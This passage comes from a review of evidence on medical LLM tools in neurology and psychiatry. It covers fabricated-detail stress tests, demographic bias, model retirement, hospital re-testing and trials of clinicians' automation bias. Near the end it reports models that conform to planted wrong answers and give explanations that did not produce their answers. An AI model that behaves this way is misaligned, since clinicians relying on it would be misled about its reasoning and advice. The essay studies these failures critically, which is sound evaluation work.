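Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 such tests and judged that only 11 resembled something a clinician might plausibly ask. They classed the invented-detail study as implausible because it relied on deliberate deception. That is fair for "serum neurostatin", which no doctor would type by accident. But typing errors, copied notes and faulty memories do introduce wrong information into records, so a wrong lithium dose copied from an old letter would be a more realistic test.

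A larger follow-up came closer to this by including hospital discharge notes. It tested 20 models, some trained specifically for medicine, on 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the models could repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. The researchers suggest that hospitals use their dataset as a stress test.

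False information can also come from the patient. The man who collapsed at work might insist that he fainted only because he had skipped breakfast. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. The patient described the case neutrally in one version, while in the other the patient was convinced of a wrong answer and stressed whatever supported it, though the conversation still included the contrary facts.

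With the convinced patient, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias did not reliably help, unlike the reminder in the Mount Sinai study. Passing the finished conversation to a reasoning model, o1-mini, and letting it choose the diagnosis worked better. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most models, though some of the gain probably came from o1-mini being better at exam questions than the weaker models. The test may overstate the danger to a clinician, who would filter out some of the patient's bias when writing the history.

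### Changing the patient

Results are harder to interpret when a test changes the patient's background than when it adds an irrelevant detail, such as owning two cats, because some characteristics should affect the advice. Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, can seriously harm an unborn baby, so a tool should be less likely to recommend it to a 25-year-old woman than to a man of the same age. A first seizure at 70 should raise more suspicion of a stroke than one at 26. A difference in advice is unjustified when nothing about the patient's risks or needs explains it, as when two people with the same depression get different treatment because one of them is Black.

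McCalla and colleagues wrote 1,152 cases of people with eating problems. Half plainly described anorexia nervosa, and half included signs that could also point to depression. Each case opened with the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income level, command of English, and whether they lived in an urban area. The researchers varied these details, kept the clinical text the same, and asked ten older models for a single diagnosis for each case.

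The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in the clear cases, whoever the patient was, but in the ambiguous cases their diagnoses varied widely with the patient's race and ethnicity.

| Patient described as | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% (calculated from the other averages) |

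Whether the patient lived in an urban area made no significant difference. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to get a depression diagnosis, and Latine patients as over nine times more likely. These figures are odds ratios, which are much larger than the ratio of the percentages when an outcome is common. Here the percentages are about 2.5 and 2.9 times as high as for White patients. Asking for a single diagnosis probably also widens the gaps. If a model rates depression as slightly more likely than another diagnosis for one patient and slightly less likely for a second, it will give them different diagnoses even though its estimates hardly differ.

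The results are harder to explain when broken down by gender. None of the 720 answers about White women gave a diagnosis of depression, so White men must have received that diagnosis about half the time. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients. The excess among Black patients therefore comes entirely from women. No obvious stereotype would produce this pattern in ten models from five companies. The texts may have differed unintentionally, although McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical wording was identical. They have published all the cases, so others can check. Until someone does, the study is better evidence that answers to unclear cases are unstable than it is of the size of the bias against any group.

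A tool arguably should consider how common a disorder is in the patient's group, especially when the symptoms are unclear. But this requires accurate prevalence figures, and past diagnoses are a poor source of them. Clinicians have tended to miss anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients, so a model trained on their records would miss it too.

A patient's race may affect models' treatment recommendations more than their diagnoses. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases, each written in three versions that left the patient's race unstated, implied that the patient was African American, or stated it. Two psychologists compared the 120 answers. They found minimal bias in diagnosis, but the models often proposed inferior treatments when the case stated or implied the patient's race. Ten cases and two raters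 are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A much larger audit tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models' recommendations on how urgently to see a patient, which tests to order and whether to do a mental health evaluation occasionally changed with the background, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. For some patients, background alone raised recommendations for mental health assessments at least sixfold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*.

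Other researchers have looked for bias and not found it. Perlis and colleagues varied race and gender in their bipolar depression cases and found no meaningful difference in the results. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites a study in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between racial and ethnic groups. These results are compatible with those of the studies that found bias, because two groups can have the same average while individual answers change. An audit that uses only clear cases and asks only for a diagnosis could also miss most of the bias.

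### Changing who asks

A busy doctor may paste a patient's message or a relative's email into a tool instead of describing the case. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each written as a clinician, a caregiver and the patient might describe it. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians, which is a reasonable difference because clinicians are already professionals.

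The treatments they mentioned differed more. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they mentioned it in 91%, 83% and 79%. The models could evidently give this information to all three groups but often left it out unless asked about medication.

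The versions differed in who was asking and also in how often they named the diagnosis. The clinician's version named it in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, the caregiver's in six and the patient's in seven. A model might therefore have left out the drug because the patient had not clearly said that they had binge-eating disorder, rather than because a patient was asking. A version in which the patient states the diagnosis would separate the two explanations.

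The wording of a question can also prompt a recommendation. When asked whether they would recommend any procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models suggested deep brain stimulation (through electrodes implanted in the brain) in 95% of answers, compared with 13% for the open question. Most answers that mentioned it reserved it for patients who had not responded to other treatments, which makes the difference less concerning. Still, a psychiatrist who wants to know whether a procedure is appropriate would do better to ask the open question first.

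### When the model changes

All these results apply to particular models, many of which have since been replaced. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in abstracts of biomedical papers published up to March 2026. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 made up 57% of these mentions. In 42% of mentions, the model had retired by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire within two years. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to retire on October 23, 2026, and GPT-5 on December 11. The problem is probably worse than this count shows, because it left out papers that gave only a general name such as "ChatGPT".

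Newer models may no longer have the failures found in older ones. GPT-4o handled patients' mistaken beliefs much better than GPT-3.5 did, so GPT-3.5's results are a poor reason to reject a current tool. But newer or larger models do not improve in every respect, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same company. In the eating-disorder study, Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% of the ambiguous cases, while the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12.9%. Two Mistral models agreed with each other barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.01).

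Users often cannot keep even one model from changing. Only 5 of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested had a dated version. They also cite a November 2026 study by Perlis, which showed that a model's depression treatment recommendations can change even when its prompt and weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. A hospital therefore has to test the whole tool as its doctors use it, rather than rely on the model's version number alone.

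Specialized medical tools have the same problem, because they often run on a general model or an adaptation of one. Medical training does not guarantee steadier answers. In the study of race and psychiatric treatment, NewMes-15, a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine, showed the most racial bias of the four models, and the general-purpose Gemini showed the least. Meditron-70B, another medical model, scored far below GPT-4o on Israel's neurology board questions. Both medical models started from older or smaller general models, which may explain their results better than the medical training does. A hospital choosing between a specialized product and a current general model should test both on the same cases.

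### Checking a tool again after an update

A hospital can repeat its own test whenever the tool changes, in addition to meeting any legal duties that the update triggers. The hospital would need a fixed set of local cases, repeated runs, and a rule, written in advance, for when to withdraw the tool.

The test cases should come from the hospital's own patients, with the best available reference standard, and stay off the internet so that no later model trains on them. Some should be pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail or the patient's background. Others should test for dangerous mistakes, such as missing the early signs of lithium poisoning. Flathers and colleagues froze their cases and lists of treatments under a version number before testing, and they save newly mentioned treatments for the next version. The hospital can do the same with new cases, but it has to keep the old ones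 to compare versions of the tool.

A few dozen cases are too few to detect a moderate decline in accuracy between versions of a model. Suppose the old version was right in 160 of 200 cases and the new one is right in 150. If the new version corrected 5 old mistakes and made 15 new ones, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. With 50 cases, a similar decline might mean 1 correction and 4 new mistakes, and a split that uneven would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

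Repeated runs matter most for dangerous mistakes. If a new version gives a dangerous answer to a case one time in five, the chance of missing it is 80% with a single run, 33% with five runs, and about 1% with twenty.

A hospital might reasonably withdraw the tool if accuracy falls by five percentage points or more, or if the new version gives a dangerous answer that the old version did not give in the same number of runs. The exact limit is a matter of judgment, but setting it before the test makes a bad result harder to explain away. The hospital should also repeat the test on a schedule, perhaps monthly, to catch unannounced changes.

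The hospital may not be able to return to the previous version if the company has retired it. When McCalla and colleagues wanted to recheck their results at a different randomness setting, both Claude models they had tested were no longer available. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the hospital can keep its own copy, and Wolfrath and colleagues recommend such models for work that must remain reproducible. However, the saved copy will still make the same mistakes, and its medical knowledge will become increasingly dated.

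## Experiments on clinicians who receive the advice

A tool that is right on 90% of its test cases will not necessarily make clinicians right 90% of the time, because they can ignore good advice or accept bad advice. To measure how well clinicians use the tool, researchers give them the same cases with and without its advice. Some of the advice has to be wrong, even if researchers must plant the errors, because otherwise a clinician who copied every answer would look like an excellent judge of the tool. When a clinician's unaided answer differs from the tool's and one of them is right, the clinician can accept or reject right advice, or accept or reject wrong advice.

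### How an accurate tool can make little difference

Suppose neurologists see 100 patients after a possible first seizure and diagnose 70 correctly on their own. A tool diagnoses 90 correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It then correctly diagnoses 27 of the 30 patients they got wrong and misdiagnoses 7 of the 70 they got right. If the other diagnoses don't change, the final number correct is 70, plus the number of those 27 patients for whom the neurologists accept the tool's diagnosis, minus the number of those 7 for whom they accept it.

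| What the neurologists do | Right advice taken (of 27) | Wrong advice taken (of 7) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse most advice | 6 | 1 | 75 |
| Take some right advice and all wrong advice | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| Take all advice | 27 | 7 | 90 |
| Take most right advice and little wrong advice | 24 | 2 | 92 |

In the first two rows, the tool is 20 points more accurate than the neurologists but raises their score by only 5 points. The remedies would differ, because the first group needs a reason to trust the tool and the second needs help spotting its mistakes. The third row is awkward for those who value clinical judgment, because neurologists who always copied the tool would score 90. When the neurologists and the tool disagree and one of them is right, overruling the tool beats copying it only if the neurologists are right more than half the time.

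*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians accepted right and wrong advice in dermatology. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a RAG tool's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They accepted the tool's advice in 110 of the 171 decisions where only the tool was right (64%). In 17 of the 48 decisions where only the tool was wrong (35%), they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The published counts imply that the tool was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying its answer.

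A clinician who agrees with wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it, so these experiments need a comparison group. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The tool analysed every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations with the suggestion on screen and 39% with it hidden. The 17-point difference is the better estimate of the harm, though it could be due to chance.

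The physicians could give up to three diagnoses per consultation, and they included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the tool and 62% without it. They could not look anything up in either condition, so the tool would probably help less when doctors have their ordinary references. One of the study's authors works for the tool's maker.

### Junior and senior psychiatrists

The most relevant experiment in psychiatry is in *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In this reader study, 60 psychiatrists (20 junior, 20 intermediate and 20 senior) diagnosed cases, considered alternative diagnoses and recommended drugs, both with and without an LLM. Two specialists scored their answers.

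| Psychiatrists | Score without LLM | Score with LLM | Seconds per case without | Seconds per case with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 22.85 | 26.25 | 536 | 293 |
| Intermediate | 26.35 | 27.9 | 337 | 217 |
| Senior | 29.0 | 30.2 | 524 | 400 |

With the LLM, junior psychiatrists scored about as well as intermediate psychiatrists did without it. Only the juniors' improvement was statistically significant, but the other groups also improved, and 20 people per group is too few to compare the gains precisely, so this doesn't establish that juniors benefit more. Seniors were two minutes faster per case with the LLM, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

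The juniors' lists of alternative diagnoses became more complete, and their drug choices scored 14% higher for accuracy. The LLM barely changed how well anyone followed treatment guidelines, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's own poor knowledge of them.

The scores combine cases with correct and incorrect advice, so they can't show how often the psychiatrists accepted a mistake. This gap is serious because some of the mistakes LLMs made when Wang and colleagues tested them alone were dangerous. A third of the models' medication errors conflicted with the patient's current condition, often because the model recommended an antidepressant for someone with marked manic or psychotic symptoms. A junior psychiatrist who spends half as long on each case may be working more efficiently or checking less.

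*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the tool's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. The tool uses BioBERT, an older kind of language model that labels text but doesn't write answers, to mark signs of autism in a child's records and suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians still in training were right 69% of the time when the tool was right and 0% when it was wrong. For fully trained clinicians, the figures were 56% and 67%.

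The published percentages imply that the 0% is based on only four decisions. The tool's mistakes came from just two cases, which may have been hard for trainees anyway. Beginners plausibly gain most from good advice and lose most from bad advice, but this study is much too small to establish that.

### Advice to treat and advice to wait

Researchers can measure how much advice changes prescribing decisions even when there is no agreed right answer. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 420 US primary care physicians. Each read a case about either a patient who might need an antidepressant or one who might need a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians gave a first opinion, then received a randomly chosen recommendation from a fictional AI tool.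 The table shows how many changed their decision.

| First opinion | Tool advised treatment or referral | Tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate for treatment or referral | 4.5% | 21.6% |
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |

Advice to treat was much more persuasive than advice against treatment. Some of the 66.7% who changed their minds would probably have done so anyway, since 18.2% of the physicians with the same first opinion changed theirs even when the tool agreed with them. After subtracting these, advice to treat changed the minds of about 48 in every 100 physicians, compared with 17 for advice against treatment.

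Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear legal liability if they ignore an explicit recommendation to act. Physicians may also have thought that referring someone or starting a common antidepressant was the safer choice when in doubt. The experiment had no set correct answer, so it doesn't show whether the changes were mistakes. The tool was also a prediction system, not an LLM that could generate fluent arguments for its recommendations.

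The physicians seemed to underestimate the tool's influence on them. Of those who first opposed treatment and were then advised to treat, only 27% said they would have decided differently without the tool. A hospital that surveys its staff to find out whether its tool affects prescribing could therefore be badly misled.

### Physicians who corrected the tool and gained nothing

In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomized trial in neurology, Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) assigned 200 patients at a clinic in Haifa to a report by a physician alone or a report that an LLM system drafted and a physician revised. The reports covered tests of the electrical activity of nerves and muscles, including electromyography (EMG). The trial measured the quality of the reports rather than patients' health. The LLM system used several copies of a GPT-4o-class model with different roles and could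 search an EMG textbook.

Three specialists who had not treated the patients scored the reports from 0 to 1, without knowing which group each came from. The findings and the diagnosis each counted for half of the score. The unedited AI drafts averaged 0.70, while physicians' reports averaged 0.94 both with and without the AI. The drafts distinguished normal from abnormal tests well, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, so most of their lost marks must have come from missed findings or from errors in naming or locating the problem.

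The design's strengths are that patients were randomly assigned, the same three physicians worked in both groups, and the scorers did not take part in the care. The researchers consider their sample too small to detect a difference, but the scores varied so little that, if the reports were independent, the data would rule out an average difference much larger than about 0.03 in either direction. The reports weren't entirely independent, because only three physicians wrote them.

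However, physicians who already score 0.94 have very little room to improve. These three averaged almost 17 years of experience with the test, so the trial provides little evidence about trainees. The scoring system was also new, and the scorers may have guessed which reports were unedited AI drafts, because these averaged 205 words, compared with 77 for a physician's report. The scorers agreed much less about the AI drafts (a kappa of about 0.32) than about the physicians' reports (0.75). The lower kappa reflects disagreement among the scorers, which makes the 0.70 less certain, though the researchers read it as a sign that the AI was inconsistent.

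The physicians rated their trust in the tool at 3.7 out of 5 but its effect on workload at only 1.7. On average, they kept 0.5 of its 3.5 recommendations per report and deleted the rest. The later review of neurology studies by Gorenshtein and colleagues, which has the same first author, cites this trial as support for using LLMs as a "copilot". Physicians did improve the AI drafts, but the drafts did not improve the physicians' reports, which is the result that matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

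### What happened when researchers planted errors

The most direct randomized test of automation bias with an LLM comes from outside neurology and psychiatry. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

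NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

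These averages include the three unaltered cases. If the errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points. A tool that made such errors in one case out of ten, instead of half of them, would then lower the average score by about 3 points. Real errors might lower scores by more than this if physicians check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right, or by less if real errors are easier to spot than planted ones.

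The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice but not that it is worse than no advice. In another trial in Pakistan with a similar format, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with an LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The scores of the two trials are not directly comparable, but physicians who received partly wrong advice in the first trial may well have done better overall than they would have alone, though any overall gain would not help the patients whose cases came with wrong advice.

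### After the 2024 GPT-4 trial

The idea that LLMs don't help doctors diagnose comes largely from one earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). Fifty US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage evidently disappeared when physicians used it.

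Later trials have mostly found a benefit. In a second trial by Goh's team, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients but increased the time they took, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 US clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, using the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. A customized GPT-4 compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's and critiqued both. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI's opinion came second and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

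Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned tool, because the model alone did about as well in both trials. The redesign is probably part of the explanation, but a smaller share of clinicians in this trial had never used generative AI (8%, compared with 32% in the earlier trial). The 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's gain may come from looking at the case a second time.

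*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and describes the 2024 trial as the only randomized one. The review was selective by design and excluded preprints. With the later trials included, its conclusion is out of date, at least for written cases.

The gains seem largest for people who score lowest without help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the students' top diagnoses were correct with an LLM and 32.4% without one. The trial of LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan found a gain of about 28 points, and Everett and colleagues found a gain of 7 to 10. The cases and models differ, but the pattern fits the results for junior and senior psychiatrists. A trial in trainees could therefore greatly overstate the gain for an experienced neurologist.

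### Whether a human in the loop makes a tool safe

Two studies support the common claim that an LLM's mistakes do little harm as long as a clinician checks every answer. In the EMG trial, physicians turned weak drafts into reports as good as their own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an image-reading model, not an LLM. Among 5,264 readings with AI help, 477 (9.1%) changed from wrong to right and only 32 (0.6%) lost accuracy.

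The dermatology study is less reassuring. Judging from its counts, the tool was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these before they saw the advice and in only 31 afterward. Physician review therefore stopped about a third of the tool's errors, and the physicians would have done better on these questions without the advice. In Pakistan, many physicians who knew that AI makes mistakes also missed the planted errors.

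So the claim is too strong as a general rule. A check works when the person doing it has enough skill, time and independent information to notice the error. The EMG physicians had long experience and their own findings to compare with the draft. A family doctor choosing a third antidepressant for the woman with persistent depression may have much less to check the advice against.

Some of these failures of human checking may come from poor training, timing or design, all of which a hospital can change, but the evidence that training helps is weaker than it looks. In the Pakistani trial that compared physicians with and without an LLM, both groups had taken the training, so the 28-point gain is the effect of access to the LLM. Nobody tested whether untrained physicians would have gained less. In the planted-error trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, though it may have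 reduced it.

The timing of the advice seems to matter. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, although overall scores did not differ significantly. But a clinician who sees the AI's opinion first may never form an independent one, and researchers cannot tell when the advice led the clinician away from a correct answer.

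An AI's diagnoses may not be independent if it receives the clinician's diagnoses first. Everett and colleagues measured how often the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the AI had already received the clinician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them.

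*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, a small experiment on GPT-4o, found an extreme version of this. The model chose the expected interpretation of a child's drawing in all ten runs when it worked alone, but in none of the ten runs in which it first received five wrong answers attributed to psychiatrists. One drawing task is weak evidence about ordinary psychiatric practice. Still, it would be sensible for the tool and the clinician to each record an answer before receiving the other's. This would also let a hospital count all four outcomes in its own clinics.

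The interface can also withhold advice when a prediction is uncertain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases that the AI got wrong were 63% accurate alone and 53% accurate with its advice. When the software hid uncertain predictions, their accuracy recovered to 62%. But they missed more people who had the condition, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as a sign that the condition was absent. Explaining the advice may also help, although *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice.

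### Loss of skill

To check a tool's advice, clinicians must also remain able to do the work without it. The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the video. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted such software and 22.4% afterwards.

The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez therefore treats it as a signal rather than proof. Spotting growths on a video also differs greatly from taking a psychiatric history, and the software was not an LLM. The mechanism is still plausible in both fields, because a trainee who always receives a ready-made list of diagnoses gets less practice thinking of the questions that separate a faint from a seizure, or depression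 from bipolar disorder.

Average scores with the tool would not reveal such a loss of skill, because the tool would compensate for the loss until the tool failed or gave bad advice. Researchers would have to test clinicians without the tool, both before they start using it and a year or two later, and compare them with similar clinicians who never had it. This comparison matters even more for trainees, who may never acquire the skill, because their own earlier scores would not show what they had missed.

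## What clinicians need in order to check an answer

Even a clinician who could do the work alone needs something to check a tool's advice against. People often call this "interpretability", but the word covers four different things, and only some of them help while seeing a patient.

- **Knowing how the model computes** means tracing an answer through the billions of numbers inside the model. Researchers can do this slowly and in part. Nobody can do it in a ten-minute consultation, and most commercial developers keep those numbers private anyway.
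- **Reading the stated reasoning** is quick. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists step-by-step explanations that averaged 189 words, about a minute's reading. But the text may not describe what produced the answer.
- **Seeing the sources** means seeing the guideline passage and the chart entries behind the advice. A link to a whole guideline is no help in ten minutes, but two quoted sentences are.
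- **Seeing how sure the model is** takes a glance. The figure is useful only if someone has checked its calibration.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians who ask for an explanation mostly seem to want the facts and rules behind the advice. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 professionals, nine of whom would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with a rationale. One said that a tool suggesting an antidepressant should weigh the bleeding risk of taking sertraline with aspirin against the heart risk of an alternative. Sixteen of the 20 also said that a tool must be simple and work inside the existing health record. A clinician interviewed for *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* was happy with established criteria such as the DSM's, but would ask of a new threshold, "Why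 is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

Clinicians' comfort with a tool is poor evidence that they can check its answers. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes doctors who felt at ease with a psychiatric decision-support tool because it explained its choices and they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. If a tool's recommendations never surprise a psychiatrist, it is unlikely to help them catch their own mistakes.

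Clinicians may also look at an explanation only when they disagree with the tool. One clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study in HIV care, said they would click for more detail if the tool's risk estimate differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. This saves time but leaves shared mistakes unchecked, such as the two wrong stroke diagnoses that the Milan neurologists and both chatbots made.

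There is little direct evidence of what neurologists want, so we have to rely on interviews in other fields. Doctors and nurses in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought explanations were more necessary for a complex diagnosis than for a simple task such as assigning beds, and some thought junior staff needed them most. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians interviewed about ECGs did not mind how an algorithm reached its answer if its accuracy was high, and one wanted "to know less, because we are overwhelmed".

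Clinicians' ratings of advice can also depend on who they think wrote it. In a 2023 experiment, 83 psychiatrists and residents in Canada read notes about an invented patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Half believed that AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and half believed that a psychiatrist had, although the text was identical. On a five-point scale, the AI label lowered the average rating of summaries from 3.48 to 3.07 and of correct recommendations from 3.61 to 3.13. Incorrect recommendations got low ratings under either label (1.86 and 1.75).

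The psychiatrists therefore noticed bad treatment advice regardless of who seemed to have given it. They were less critical of bad summaries, rating them 2.95 on average against 3.60 for good ones, even though they could check the summaries against the full notes. One of the bad summaries left out the patient's side effects. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show what the psychiatrists would have prescribed.

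### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

The classic experiment in psychiatry predates LLM tools. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US prescribers, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had already scored each drug as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers wrote the recommendations presented as machine output, and made one in three wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation, some with an uninformative one (that the advice was based on diagnosis codes), some with four features of the patient's history, and some with prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

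| What the prescriber saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation, all versions | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, features of the history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Overall, prescribers scored 0.356 with recommendations and 0.357 without them. Always taking the tool's first choice would have scored 0.667.

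Jacobs and colleagues correctly emphasize that prescribers did significantly worse with wrong advice explained by features of the history than with no advice. But scores were also low when wrong advice came with no explanation, and the gap of 0.036 between the two versions is well within chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that the explanation caused the worse performance. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations clearly protected prescribers from a wrong recommendation.

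Spitzer and colleagues got a more encouraging result with an LLM. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

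The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures hardly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases with the reasoning and in 25% to 31% without it. The reasoning group's better results must have come largely from following right advice more often. That group also received slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it didn't. The group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but the reasoning made no significant difference in cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

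A ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, protected radiologists less well against wrong answers. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. The comparison is rough because the errors occurred on different cases in each format, but the result is a concern for neurology tools that return a ranked list.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on questions from a law-school admission test. Participants overcame 47.5% of the AI's mistakes when they read an LLM's explanation and 27.5% when they saw only its answer. One likely reason is that such a question contains everything needed to test the explanation's argument. A clinician would need the patient's chart to check a statement such as "two antidepressants have failed."

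Outside such puzzles, explanations seem to persuade people more reliably than they help them judge an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also describes dermatology experiments in which LLM explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

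### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

An explanation is called faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer. Researchers usually test this from the outside, by changing something and asking the model again.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six mostly small models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time. Deleting a concept changed the answer only 23% of the time, and only 19% of the time when the concept was a symptom, which is a concern for psychiatry because its diagnoses rely heavily on symptoms. They conclude that models often cite reasons that did not determine their answers.

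This test is too strict, because good evidence often overlaps. If a neurologist diagnoses a faint because a man felt light-headed, turned grey and recovered within seconds, removing any one of these facts would not change the diagnosis, so the test would count all three reasons as unused. Overlap may also explain why deletions changed fewer right answers than wrong ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Easy questions probably contain more clues than are needed to answer them, and a model that is guessing may change its answer for no reason.

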